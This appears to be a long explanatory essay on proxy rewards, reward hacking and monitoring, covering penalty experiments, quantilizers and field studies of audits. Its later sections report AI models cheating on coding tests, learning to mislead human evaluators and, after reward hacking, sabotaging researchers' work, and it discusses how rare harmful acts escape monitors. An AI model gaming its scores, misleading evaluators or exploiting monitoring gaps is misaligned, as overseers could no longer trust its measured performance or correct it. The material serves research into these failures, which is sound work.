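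The bounds are much too cautious when errors are well behaved. With jointly normal savings and *r* = 0.7, taking the best of ten offers gains 1.08 standard deviations of true saving, but either bound guarantees only 0.09. For the best of 100, the gain is 1.76, but the bounds guarantee no improvement. A principal who knows only the correlation can't tell whether their case resembles the normal offers or the gloves.

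### Five experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated settings, each with a true reward that the agent didn't see during training.

In the traffic simulation, a few autonomous vehicles share a road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute. An agent that maximises speed parks a vehicle on the on-ramp, which lets motorway traffic flow while the cars behind it wait indefinitely. In the glucose simulation, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. In the pandemic simulation, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits the political damage they cause. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

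The fifth setting is training a language model on human preferences. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward.

One base policy imitated a standard model of human driving, another an established insulin controller, and a third a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies. In the tomato task, the base policy was a trained robot that took a random action 10 per cent of the time, and for the language model it was the model before preference training. In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and maximising the proxy made the true reward worse.

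The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. Each penalty row shows the best result for that kind of penalty.

| | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 6.33 | 16.94 |
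| Proxy, penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | −10.24 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | 8.54 | not run |

The traffic agent did about 25 times worse than the base policy when trained with no penalty, but it halved the loss when penalised for leaving the base policy's occupancy measure. The gain for the language model was small. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train that model on the "true" reward because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

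These results are for the best penalty strength. Liu and colleagues object that choosing it required looking at the true reward, which a real designer can't do. The choice mattered in the traffic simulation, where a chi-squared penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a median of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. At half the best strength, the median was good but the runs varied enormously.

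### Why limiting single actions is not enough

Developers usually penalise changes in the probabilities of an agent's actions in each situation, but small changes can add up. Suppose a hospital's purchasing program has a 1 per cent chance each week of signing a permanent, exclusive contract with a poor supplier. If that chance rises to 2 per cent, the program's behaviour in any one week barely changes, but the chance that the hospital is stuck with the supplier after 50 weeks rises from 39 to 64 per cent.

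In the insulin example, similarly, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each dose stayed close to the base policy action by action, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. No penalty on action probabilities improved on the base policy, but a penalty on occupancy did, because it applies to the situations the agent reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, however the designer scales it, there is an environment with an *r*-correlated proxy in which some policy raises the penalised objective and lowers the true reward. Their proof uses an agent that doubles its small chance of entering a state it can't leave.

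The two kinds of penalty are identical for a language model that gives one answer to one prompt. They differ once the model holds a conversation or uses tools, because other people and systems then partly determine the situation it faces next.

The theorem also gives a reason to use chi-squared divergence instead of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure behind the earlier limits on detection. Kullback–Leibler divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more common an action has become, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. The experiments support this choice less firmly than they support the choice of occupancy. In the pandemic simulation, the best result came from a Kullback–Leibler penalty. For the language model, GPT-4o mini judged the trained policy's answers against the base policy's. In the median run, it preferred the trained policy's answers 52.8 per cent of the time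 with chi-squared and 51.5 per cent with Kullback–Leibler. The difference was clearer in one of the five Kullback–Leibler runs, which hacked the proxy and produced answers that were preferred only 12 per cent of the time. Practice has changed little, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the Kullback–Leibler penalty as the typical one for training on human feedback.

### Rare acts and what a monitor sees

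The distance from the base policy that voids the guarantee is measured differently from the distance a monitor detects. Suppose the base policy pays for goods that never arrived on one order in a million. A new program does so on one order in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before.

Someone who examines a single order has almost no chance of noticing the change, because under any alarm rule the probability of an alarm rises by at most one percentage point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also small, about 0.08. But the act is now 10,000 times as common and makes up 1% of what the program does, so *χ*² is about 100. At *r* = 0.9, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 4.4 standard deviations.

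The act can do great harm and still be consistent with a high correlation. When *r* is 0.9, the proxy leaves 19 per cent of the variance in true reward unexplained, and one act could account for all of it. An act with a base probability of one in a million could therefore be √(0.19 × 1,000,000), or 436, standard deviations worse than the proxy predicts. If true savings have a standard deviation of $1,000 per order, that is a loss of $436,000. The average cost to the hospital is 44 cents per order under the base policy and $4,360 under the new program.

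More records help only if they show something unusual about the payment and the auditor can recognise the act. An auditor who recognises it and examines every order has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it within about 300 orders, by which time the program has committed it about three times. If the auditor examines one order in fifty, reaching the same chance takes about 15,000 orders, and the program commits the act about 150 times.

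Behaviour with a small enough *χ*² for a strong guarantee also looks familiar to a monitor. The probability that a single observation triggers any given alarm changes by at most half of √*χ*², so a *χ*² of 0.01 changes it by at most 5 percentage points. However, a monitor may also find behaviour familiar when its *χ*² is far too large for a strong guarantee.

The same difficulty affects the experiments, because Laidlaw and colleagues couldn't calculate the distance directly. They trained a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's and used its output to estimate *χ*² and set the penalty. To keep training stable, they excluded the highest and lowest 1 per cent of values from the *χ*² estimate. In the invoice example, this could remove every instance of the act and reduce the estimate from 100 to about zero. They also capped the penalty on any single step.

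Liu and colleagues found that this second network had received too little training. Agents still did things that the base policy never did, and training the network for longer greatly reduced this behaviour. The researchers detected no such behaviour in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but they warn that the network may have missed rare events.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had earlier proposed the *q-quantilizer*, which ranks the base policy's actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, weighting each action by its base probability. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base policy. The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that from the base policy, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

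In the invoice example, a 0.01-quantilizer would commit the act on at most one order in 10,000, at an average cost of no more than $44 per order. Its *χ*² is 1/*q* − 1, or 99, almost the same as the program's, but the program did a hundred times as much damage because it concentrated its whole departure from the base policy on one act.

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. Likewise, the top tenth of the glove offers contains nine good offers and the bad one, so a 0.1-quantilizer saves $25 on average, more than a buyer who takes the best of ten random offers. A 0.01-quantilizer can only choose the bad gloves, and loses $20.

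*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result as a lower bound on true reward. If the proxy never understates the true reward, and overstates it by *k* on average under the base policy, then a *q*-quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus *k*/*q*. The glove records overstate one offer in a hundred by $60, so *k* is $0.60. For *q* = 0.1, the bound is $31 − $6 = $25, which is exactly what the quantilizer achieves.

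Under that assumption, no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the proxy may understate the true reward by any amount but overstate it only by a limited amount, either imitating the base policy or maximising the proxy has the better guarantee. If errors in both directions are unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee, because a large hidden benefit in some familiar actions could offset a large hidden harm in others. *k* would then look small even when the quantilizer picks the harmful ones. The correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem prevents this by limiting the variance of the errors, which limits their size in both directions.

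Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games, with human play as the base policy. The quantilizers beat agents that maximised the proxy in all three. A 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation in a game about a hopping robot. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the pinball game, the only one where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of human games, so they only approximated the design in the theorem.

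Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Over ten decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer could make a given sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as before, so the guarantee is useless if the harm comes from the whole sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming, roughly, that the harm at each step is independent of the harm at other steps. Using the occupancy measure avoids this compounding because rewards are added up step by step, but the description of each situation must then include any history that affects the reward.

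### What the guarantee requires

The principal has to know *r*. With a proxy gain of 1 and a *χ*² of 4, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if *r* is above 0.87, so a principal who believes *r* is 0.9 when it is 0.8 has no guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a learned proxy has an *r* of at least 0.9 if its mean squared error under the base policy is at most 10 per cent of the variance in true reward. But measuring that error requires a sample of true rewards, which can easily miss rare acts. A hospital whose sample of glove offers missed the bad one would estimate *r* as 1, and the formula would impose no limit on distance. Liu and colleagues say there is not yet a principled method for choosing *r*.

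The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that does something the base policy never does. The correlation places no limit on how bad such an action could be, and Carey's restatement of Taylor's result also allows an unlimited loss. How often this happens depends on how finely the principal describes actions. If every order with a new combination of price, date and supplier counts as a new action, almost everything the agent does is unfamiliar. If "paying an invoice" counts as one action, a fraudulent payment looks familiar, but the theorem requires each action to have a fixed true reward, and this one no longer does. *When to use quantilization* defends relying on the base policy on the grounds that people may forget to mention a failure when they specify the reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This argument covers only familiar mistakes, and a more capable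 agent may find others.

Staying close to a poor base policy limits the gain. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the base policy is nearly optimal, a policy with a positive guarantee will be too. They also construct cases, for any *r* between 0 and 1, where a better policy exists within the base policy's range of behaviour but the bound never rises above zero. In their experiments, training with the best penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 21 per cent in the pandemic one. The definition of hacking is also weak when the base policy is poor. If the hospital's base policy is a corrupt buyer, for example, a program that steals slightly less doesn't count as hacking.

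Much of a highly capable agent's value may come from unfamiliar behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weakening a system's optimisation restricts all of its planning and execution, and that the added safety is unlikely to justify the lost performance.

Improving the proxy may allow the agent to move further from its base policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores where it might otherwise overestimate. A language model trained on these scores did better without a penalty for leaving the base policy, whereas one trained with an ordinary reward model did better with the penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy, and proves under its assumptions that the repaired proxy isn't hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

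## What happens when monitoring is changed: field experiments and AI systems

In the models, closer monitoring can reduce an agent's divergence, shift it to behavior that isn't monitored, or have no effect because the agent did not want to diverge further anyway. To find out which happens in practice, researchers have to vary the monitoring and measure the divergence without relying on the agent's own reports.

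### Certain audits of village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, did this by digging holes in roads. He studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road under a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than the average village's annual budget. In each village, an elected team bought the sand, rocks and gravel, hired the workers and reported the costs.

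The government's audit agency normally examined about 4 per cent of these projects. Olken chose subdistricts at random, and the 283 study villages in them learned that the agency would certainly audit their roads. They heard this after receiving their budgets but before buying anything. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting. The other 325 villages still faced the usual 4 per cent chance of an audit.

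After construction, engineers dug ten holes at random points in each road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with the cost the village had reported. The villagers heard nothing about this survey until the surveyors arrived, so they could not build the road with it in mind. Because some material always gets lost in construction, he also built four short test roads to measure how much was lost when nobody was stealing.

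The table shows the approximate percentage of reported spending that Olken could not account for. Its last two columns come from a second experiment, in which he sent hundreds of villagers invitations to the meetings where the team explained how it had spent the money. The two experiments overlapped, so both of those columns include some villages that were certain to be audited.

| | Audit unlikely | Audit certain | No invitations | Invitations |
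|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main items in the road | 27.7 | 19.2 | 25.2 | 23.0 |
| Materials only | 24.0 | 16.2 | 20.9 | 22.1 |
| Unskilled labour only | 31.2 | 23.1 | 36.9 | 18.0 |

Making an audit certain reduced missing spending on the road by 8.5 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when Olken included extra works such as culverts and retaining walls. The road-only estimate is less secure because it drops to 4.8 points and loses statistical significance in a version of the analysis that in effect discards 13 of the 50 groups within which he randomised. He settles on a reduction of about 8 points, or 30 per cent of the original level. Raising the risk of an audit from 4 to 100 per cent therefore left about 70 per cent of the missing spending in place.

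The reduction came from the threat of an audit. Villages that auditors visited during construction and promised to visit again afterwards did no better than villages that received only the promise. The engineers also finished their survey before the final audits began.

The teams took nearly all of the missing money by overstating quantities rather than prices, even in villages where an audit was unlikely. Anyone can ask a quarry what gravel costs, but it is hard to tell how much of it lies under a finished road. In the terms used earlier, the undetected range was much wider for quantities than for prices.

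### Why so much stayed missing

Agents who are certain to be audited may still escape punishment. Olken's auditors reported at least one fault in 90 per cent of the villages, but most of the faults were in paperwork. Half the villages had not kept the daily expenditure ledger properly, 38 per cent had not followed the rules for procurement, and 17 per cent lacked receipts. In one village the auditors found no receipt for 300 sacks of cement, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that anyone stole them.

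The auditors do not seem to have taken bribes to hide what they knew. Their scores for each village generally agreed with the engineers' independent scores. Villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist had 5.5 points less missing spending. The auditors could tell which villages were worse, but they could seldom prove a crime, and prosecutions of village officials were rare in any case.

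Becker compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty. Suppose a team can take $1,700, about 19 per cent of a typical grant, and is certain to be audited. If the audit has a one in ten chance of leading to punishment, the punishment would have to be worth $17,000 to deter a risk-neutral team. An official who only has to explain a missing receipt at a village meeting faces a much smaller penalty.

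Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose from an embarrassing report. In their villages, Olken's estimates suggest that a guaranteed audit would reduce missing spending to about 6 per cent. He didn't assign the election dates, so these villages may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with larger penalties making monitoring more effective.

### Where the divergence moved

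The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it. In villages that were certain to be audited, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to have a paid job on the project, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. These effects are large, given that only 30 per cent of the households surveyed had anyone working on the road for pay.

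Officials may have hired relatives as a substitute for stealing. Olken suggests that hiring relatives is a worse way to profit from a project, and that officials turned to it when the audits made stealing harder. In the simple model with two separate limits, by contrast, tightening one limit does not change the other departure.

Olken regards the evidence for nepotism as suggestive but not definitive. Officials who expected an audit may instead have hired relatives because they wanted a good road and trusted their relatives to work hard. If so, they should also have hired more people with many social ties in the village, since those workers have a reputation to protect. Olken found no clear increase in such hiring, and officials' relatives more often held the better-paid skilled jobs.

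The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 15 people, or 40 per cent. They halved missing spending on labour but did not reduce it on materials. Labour made up only about a fifth of what the villages spent on the road, so total missing spending barely changed.

Villagers' suspicions of corruption were related to inflated prices for materials and almost unrelated to missing labour costs, so better knowledge of wages does not explain why they concentrated on them. But a common fraud was to persuade people to work unpaid and then bill the project for their wages. Someone who exposed this could hope to get the money, whereas exposing missing gravel would only make the road slightly better for everyone. The invitations did less to protect wages in villages where more of the workers came from outside and so could not attend the meetings.

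In some villages Olken also attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations. On average the forms had little effect on missing spending. They reduced it only where schools handed them out, because village officials could steer the forms they handed out towards their supporters.

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) built on this experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* to study how the two kinds of monitoring interacted. They found that villagers' participation substantially reduced missing spending where an audit was not certain, but that the effect vanished where one was. They argue that people stop watching when they believe a credible authority is doing it for them. If the first auditor relaxes, a second is worth less than calculated earlier, because that calculation assumed the first would carry on as before.

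### One audit risk, three responses

The villages all faced the same kind of temptation, but a study in Brazil tested the same change in monitoring on several kinds of work. The country's federal audit agency picks municipalities to audit by public lottery. For *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2011) worked with the agency to raise the annual risk of an audit from about 5 to about 25 per cent in 120 municipalities. In 2009 the agency wrote to the 120 mayors that it would audit 30 of their municipalities a year later. The researchers then compared those 30 with 30 municipalities that had faced the usual risk, and for some results added another 60 that the agency had audited two months before.

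In procurement, the share of audited money involved in corruption fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15. Most of the improvement came in purchases where officials could restrict competition and choose the supplier. Corruption in open auctions was lower to begin with and didn't change.

In health care, the same increase in risk had no detectable effect, although there was plenty to improve. Many patients reported that no doctor or dentist had seen them when they needed one, or that the health post was closed during its stated hours. Nothing changed in the third area, a cash benefit for poor families, either, but most families and administrators there were already following the rules.

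Zamboni and Litschig attribute the differences to how likely and how severe punishment is. A procurement official has to document each step of a purchase, so an auditor can prove an irregularity, and the penalties include fines and prison. If patients complain that a health post was closed, the staff can deny it, and an auditor who arrives months later cannot tell who is right. The staff also face nothing worse than dismissal. In the benefit programme, neighbours and local managers can see roughly what a family earns and how many children it has, so fraud is risky even without an audit.

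A finding that monitoring had no effect can thus have opposite explanations. The health workers still had a lot of room to diverge from the government's interests, because the audits gave it no proof. The families had little room to diverge even before the audit risk rose, or little wish to do so.

The Brazilian procurement result is about six times as large as the Indonesian one per percentage point of audit risk (10 points for a 20-point rise, against 8 points for a 96-point rise). But the two measures aren't equivalent, because the Brazilian one includes the money in any purchase where auditors found corruption, while the Indonesian one includes only the money that disappeared.

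The Brazilian measure also comes from the audits themselves. A mayor who expects auditors may buy more honestly, or may buy as before and keep better records, and the auditors could find fewer problems either way. Olken could partly check for this because his engineers measured the roads separately. The Brazilian officials could also have shifted corrupt purchases to non-federal funds, or postponed them until the risk of an audit returned to normal. Zamboni and Litschig had no data to rule out either possibility.

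### Cameras in classrooms

A teacher's absence is easier to see than missing gravel, because it leaves a one-teacher school closed. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, studied such schools in rural Rajasthan, run by the non-governmental organisation Seva Mandir. Seva Mandir knew that its teachers were often away. It scolded the worst offenders and threatened to dismiss them, but unannounced visits before the experiment still found 44 per cent of teachers absent.

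Seva Mandir gave cameras to the teachers of 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera recorded the time. A day counted as attended if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and showed at least eight children. Teachers received 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' attendance and 50 rupees for every further day. In 56 comparison schools, teachers continued to receive a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

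Over 30 months of separate unannounced visits, teachers were absent 21 per cent of the time in the camera schools and 42 per cent in the others. There was little sign that they had tricked the cameras. The researchers had both photographs and a visit for the same day in 1,337 cases, and in 4 per cent of these the photographs showed a valid day but the visitor found that the teacher had left partway through. Visitors more often found the school open when the photographs did not show a valid day, in many cases because the teacher had kept it open for less than five hours.

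The remaining absences differ from the missing money in Indonesia because Seva Mandir knew about nearly all of them. A teacher who stayed at home lost 50 rupees, or nothing after missing most of the month, and some days off were worth more than that to the teacher. Better cameras would not have prevented this loss, which remained even though attendance was monitored almost perfectly. It is similar to the loss at the hospital that knew about its buyer's favouritism and found it too expensive to stop.

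### Was it the cameras or the pay?

The programme changed monitoring and pay at once, so a simple comparison of schools can't separate their effects, but the pay rule offers a way to do so. A teacher who has been ill, for example, may have worked only five of the first 21 working days in a month of 26. Even perfect attendance from then on would bring the total only to ten, so the teacher would receive 500 rupees either way. When the next month begins, each day worked counts towards the bonus again. The camera records attendance in the same way in both periods.

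Duflo and colleagues found that teachers in this position became more likely to attend when a new month began. Teachers who had already passed ten days showed no such jump. Fear of dismissal could produce the same pattern only if it also reset every month. But Seva Mandir dismissed nobody during the study, and its head of education said they judged teachers over a year or more.

The researchers then fitted a model of teachers' daily decisions about whether to attend to data from the camera schools. In the versions that best described teachers' behaviour, removing the bonus brought predicted attendance close to that in the comparison schools, so the money alone can explain the whole difference. No school had a camera without a bonus, so the study can't rule out that cameras alone would have had some effect. But the result suggests that the information mattered mainly because Seva Mandir could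 use it to set pay.

### Side effects of measuring one thing

When the visitors found a school open, teachers were as likely to be teaching in the camera schools as in the others, even though the bonus rewarded only presence. Multitask theory suggests that such a bonus would reduce effort in class. Pupils in the camera schools received more days of instruction, and after a year their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher. Duflo and colleagues infer that teaching takes little extra effort once a teacher is in the room. If so, doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, as in the earlier formula when *s* is negative.

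Paying teachers for test scores can produce a different result, because a teacher can change the score without teaching anything. To find Chicago teachers who had altered their pupils' answers, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for suspicious answer patterns and sudden gains that disappeared the following year. They studied what happens when a measure becomes important to the people who produce it, and did not vary how closely anyone watched the teachers. Attendance photographs are harder to fake, and a real photograph requires the teacher to do what the school wants.

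*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* found that monitoring one part of a simpler job harmed a part that was not monitored. Students were hired to identify euro coins, and the experiment varied whether their work was checked and how heavily mistakes were penalised. Checking improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh, but it made the students considerably less punctual whether the penalties were harsh or mild. It had no effect on theft, and 10 per cent of the students stole.

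The multitask model explains only part of this. It implies that a mild penalty should do less damage than a harsh one, but punctuality fell under both. Some students may have resented the checks, in which case the checks changed their objective as well as the penalty for mistakes.

### Workers who did not respond

Becker's formula treats everyone as a "rational cheater", someone who shirks whenever they gain more than they lose by it. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), who use the term in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, tested this at call centres by experimentally varying how closely the employer monitored its staff. A significant fraction of employees took advantage of weaker monitoring, as the formula predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes. Whether employees responded was related to how they thought the employer treated them in general.

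The earlier model, with its loss of min(|*β*|, *ρ*)²/2, can describe both groups. Suppose half the employees want to go as far as |*β*| = 1 and half as far as |*β*| = 5, and that weaker monitoring raises the undetected range *ρ* from 2 to 4. The loss from each employee in the first half stays at 0.5, while the loss from each in the second half rises from 2 to 8. The average loss rises from 1.25 to 4.25, which doesn't match the change in either half.

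Of these field experiments, this one comes closest to addressing correlation and monitoring together. If employees who think well of their employer also share more of its aims, then the effect of monitoring depended on how closely interests were aligned. But the experiment did not assign employees' opinions of their employer. An employee who is inclined to cheat may resent the company for other reasons, or may justify the cheating by calling the company unfair. Treating staff better might then change their opinions without changing their conduct.

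Even a pure rational cheater may take time to discover what monitoring allows, and the people who do the monitoring may change as well. Several studies that Zamboni and Litschig review followed the effects for long enough to show this:

- When the city of Buenos Aires began to compare what its hospitals paid for basic supplies, prices fell by about 15 per cent at first but were only about 10 per cent lower nine months later.
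- An Indian programme that recorded nurses' attendance reduced absence for a while. Within 18 months it had no effect, because the programme's own administrators had undermined it.
- Municipalities in Puerto Rico that had an audit just before an election were 67 per cent less corrupt in the short run than those that had one just after. By the next audits there was no difference.

The effect of the cameras in Rajasthan lasted longer. Four years after the programme began, attendance was 72 per cent in the camera schools and 61 per cent in the others. This 11-point gap was about half the original one.

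### When an AI system's score and its work differ

Olken's method of comparing a report with an independent measurement also suits AI systems that write software. Suppose a hospital's developers judge a coding program by whether its code passes a set of tests, then check the same code in a way the program cannot see or influence. If the code passes the tests on 80 of 100 tasks but does what the hospital wanted on only 60, the 20-task difference corresponds to the missing spending in the villages.

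*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) cites experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) and Ma and colleagues (2026) as evidence that coding agents show such gaps between measured success and intended performance. The model is not always the cause, and Raj and colleagues (2026), whom Pinter also cites, address how to distinguish a model's own failures from failures elsewhere in the system that runs it. Olken faced the same difficulty with village roads, where bad building can look like theft. He dealt with it by checking aspects of quality that cost little to get right, such as the shape of the rocks, because a thief has no reason to neglect them.

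The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated, and METR says they are not robust.

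An example shows how the range can become so wide. Suppose that on tasks of a certain length a model succeeds honestly in 30 runs out of 100, cheats in 40 and fails in the other 30. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as success. The model's horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule, matches their length under the second and is longer under the third. If the success rate changes slowly as tasks get longer, a 20-point difference in it changes the horizon a great deal.

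METR's range shows how much the measured result depends on somebody detecting the cheating. A principal who saw only the final score would have the highest figure and no sign that a much lower one was possible. The range does not show how closer monitoring would change the model's behavior, because its figures come from scoring the same runs differently.

### When the evaluators shape the agent

The agents in the field experiments already had their aims when the monitoring changed. When an AI system is being trained, an evaluator's mistakes can also affect what it learns to do. In an early demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on people's approval in question answering and programming. The models became better at convincing human evaluators, who had little time to check each answer, but no better at the tasks.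 The evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than before.

This is close to the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues had described in theory and tested only with simulated evaluators. The models' training consisted largely of practice on their evaluators, whereas in the Indonesian villages no such practice had made the auditors worse at judging roads. The models date from 2024, so we can infer little about current ones from the size of the effect.

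MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied how training on badly scored tasks affects a model's behavior elsewhere. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on tasks whose scoring it could exploit. The model learned to exploit the scoring, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those scores, including some that gave it a chance to sabotage the researchers' work.

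Further training on human feedback then improved the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation, which most of that training resembled, but misbehaviour persisted in some tasks where the model acted more independently. As in Indonesia, divergence persisted outside what was monitored, but for a different reason. The Indonesian officials could see what the auditors checked and adjust to it, whereas the model may only have learned from the cases in its training.

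In one remedy, the researchers kept the monitoring the same but told the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable in that setting. The model continued to exploit the scoring, but far less of the misbehaviour spread to other tasks. The same actions earned the same reward with or without the instruction, so the instruction seems to have changed what the model learned from being rewarded. Better detection during training also helped, because a model that never got away with cheating had no rewarded cheating to generalise from.

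Other experiments with AI systems vary related factors but not monitoring itself. The over-optimisation experiments described earlier vary how hard a system pursues a proxy, and the penalty experiments vary how far it may move from familiar behaviour. Neither shows how an agent responds to closer monitoring.

### Why the joint effect is hard to measure

To measure how far an agent can diverge at each combination of correlation and monitoring, a researcher would have to vary both and test whether the effect of one depends on the other. Olken, Zamboni and Litschig varied only the monitoring. In Rajasthan, the cameras came with a new pay rule, so both changed together. Flory, Leibbrandt and List, in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, varied only the correlation, by changing how an employer paid more than 80 call-centre workers. They studied how the contracts affected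 cheating and sabotage in an experiment that covered more than 6,500 calls to donors.

Varying both the audits and the contract requires a much larger study. Suppose Olken had also randomly given half the subdistricts a contract that let the building team share in the value of a good road. To see whether audits matter less under that contract, he would have to estimate the effect of audits in each half and subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate would be less precise because it uses only half the villages, and the difference would combine the errors of both. Its standard error would be twice that of the overall effect of audits.

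In Olken's simplest comparison for the road, the standard error of the overall effect was 4.4 percentage points. The difference between the two halves would have a standard error of about 8.8 points, so to be statistically significant at the 5% level it would have to reach about 17 points, twice the entire effect of the audits. To measure the difference as precisely as the overall effect, he would need four times as many subdistricts, or about 2,400 villages.

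A trial that covers a small part of the economy may also misjudge what happens when everyone adopts closer monitoring. Pinter shows this in a theoretical model of firms that delegate computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values its firm's profit but also a proxy score, and can divert capacity from useful work to raise the score. In the simplest version, the agent diverts capacity until

value of one more unit of useful work = *ψ*/(*b₀* + *b*),

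where *b* is the amount diverted, *ψ* is how much the agent cares about the score, and *b₀* is a constant. Suppose *ψ* and *b₀* are both 1 and one more unit of useful work is worth 0.25 to the agent. It then diverts 3 units.

Now suppose one firm pays for checks that halve *ψ*. Its agent diverts only 1 unit. If every firm does the same, their agents do more useful work, and the firms compete for the staff who work alongside them. Wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable. If its value falls to 0.20, each agent diverts 1.5 units, so a trial at one firm would have overstated the benefit. These numbers are illustrative. Pinter had no measured values for the full model and asked several AI models to suggest plausible ones, which implied fairly little diversion.

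A larger study would be cheaper with AI systems, because a researcher can run copies of the same program thousands of times, with and without a monitor, for far less money than it takes to build roads. Varying the correlation between the proxy and the principal's interests is harder, because two groups of programs trained on different rewards might both learn to favour suppliers with large catalogues. The researcher would then have randomised the reward and the monitoring without knowing whether the two groups pursued different things.

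## Choosing between closer alignment, better monitoring and less discretion

A principal can restrain an agent by finding one whose aims are closer to its own, watching it more closely, or allowing it fewer choices. The experiments so far vary one thing at a time, so the principal has to rely largely on models to choose between these options. In the earlier model, the agent goes as far as it wants or as far as it can without being noticed, whichever is less, so tightening the looser limit has no effect. Restrictions can also waste what the agent knows. A hospital hires a buyer partly for the buyer's knowledge, and a rule that limits the buyer's choices wastes some of it. The model leaves out this loss because its principal already knows what it wants done.

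### What a cap costs

Holmström began the study of this trade-off in the late 1970s, and Melumad and Shibano developed it in 1991. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version. The agent knows the right decision and the principal doesn't, but the agent always prefers a somewhat higher one. The principal can't use pay to change that preference and can only decide which choices to permit.

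Suppose the right number of boxes of gloves to order for the winter is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10,000. The buyer learns the number from the wards but wants to order 1,000 more, because it is the buyer who hears the complaints when gloves run out. In units of 10,000 boxes, the right order is *x*, the buyer wants *x* + *b* with *b* = 0.1, and the hospital's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and *x*.

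If the buyer has a free hand, the hospital always loses *b*². If the hospital ignores the buyer and always orders 0.5, it loses 1/12 on average, the variance of *x*. It can also let the buyer choose any order up to a cap *C*. When *x* is below *C* − *b*, the buyer orders *x* + *b* and the loss is *b*². When *x* is higher, the buyer orders *C* and the loss is (*C* − *x*)². The average is

loss = *b*²(*C* − *b*) + *b*³/3 + (1 − *C*)³/3.

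Raising the cap changes the loss at the rate *b*² − (1 − *C*)², which is zero at *C* = 1 − *b*. This is the best cap, and it leaves a loss of *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ for any *b* up to 1/2. The buyer hits it whenever *x* lies between 1 − 2*b* and 1. The cap is the midpoint of that range, which is the amount the hospital would order itself if it knew only that the buyer wanted at least the cap.

| *b* | Best cap | Loss with a free hand | Loss with a fixed order | Loss with the best cap |
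|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 | 0.0087 |
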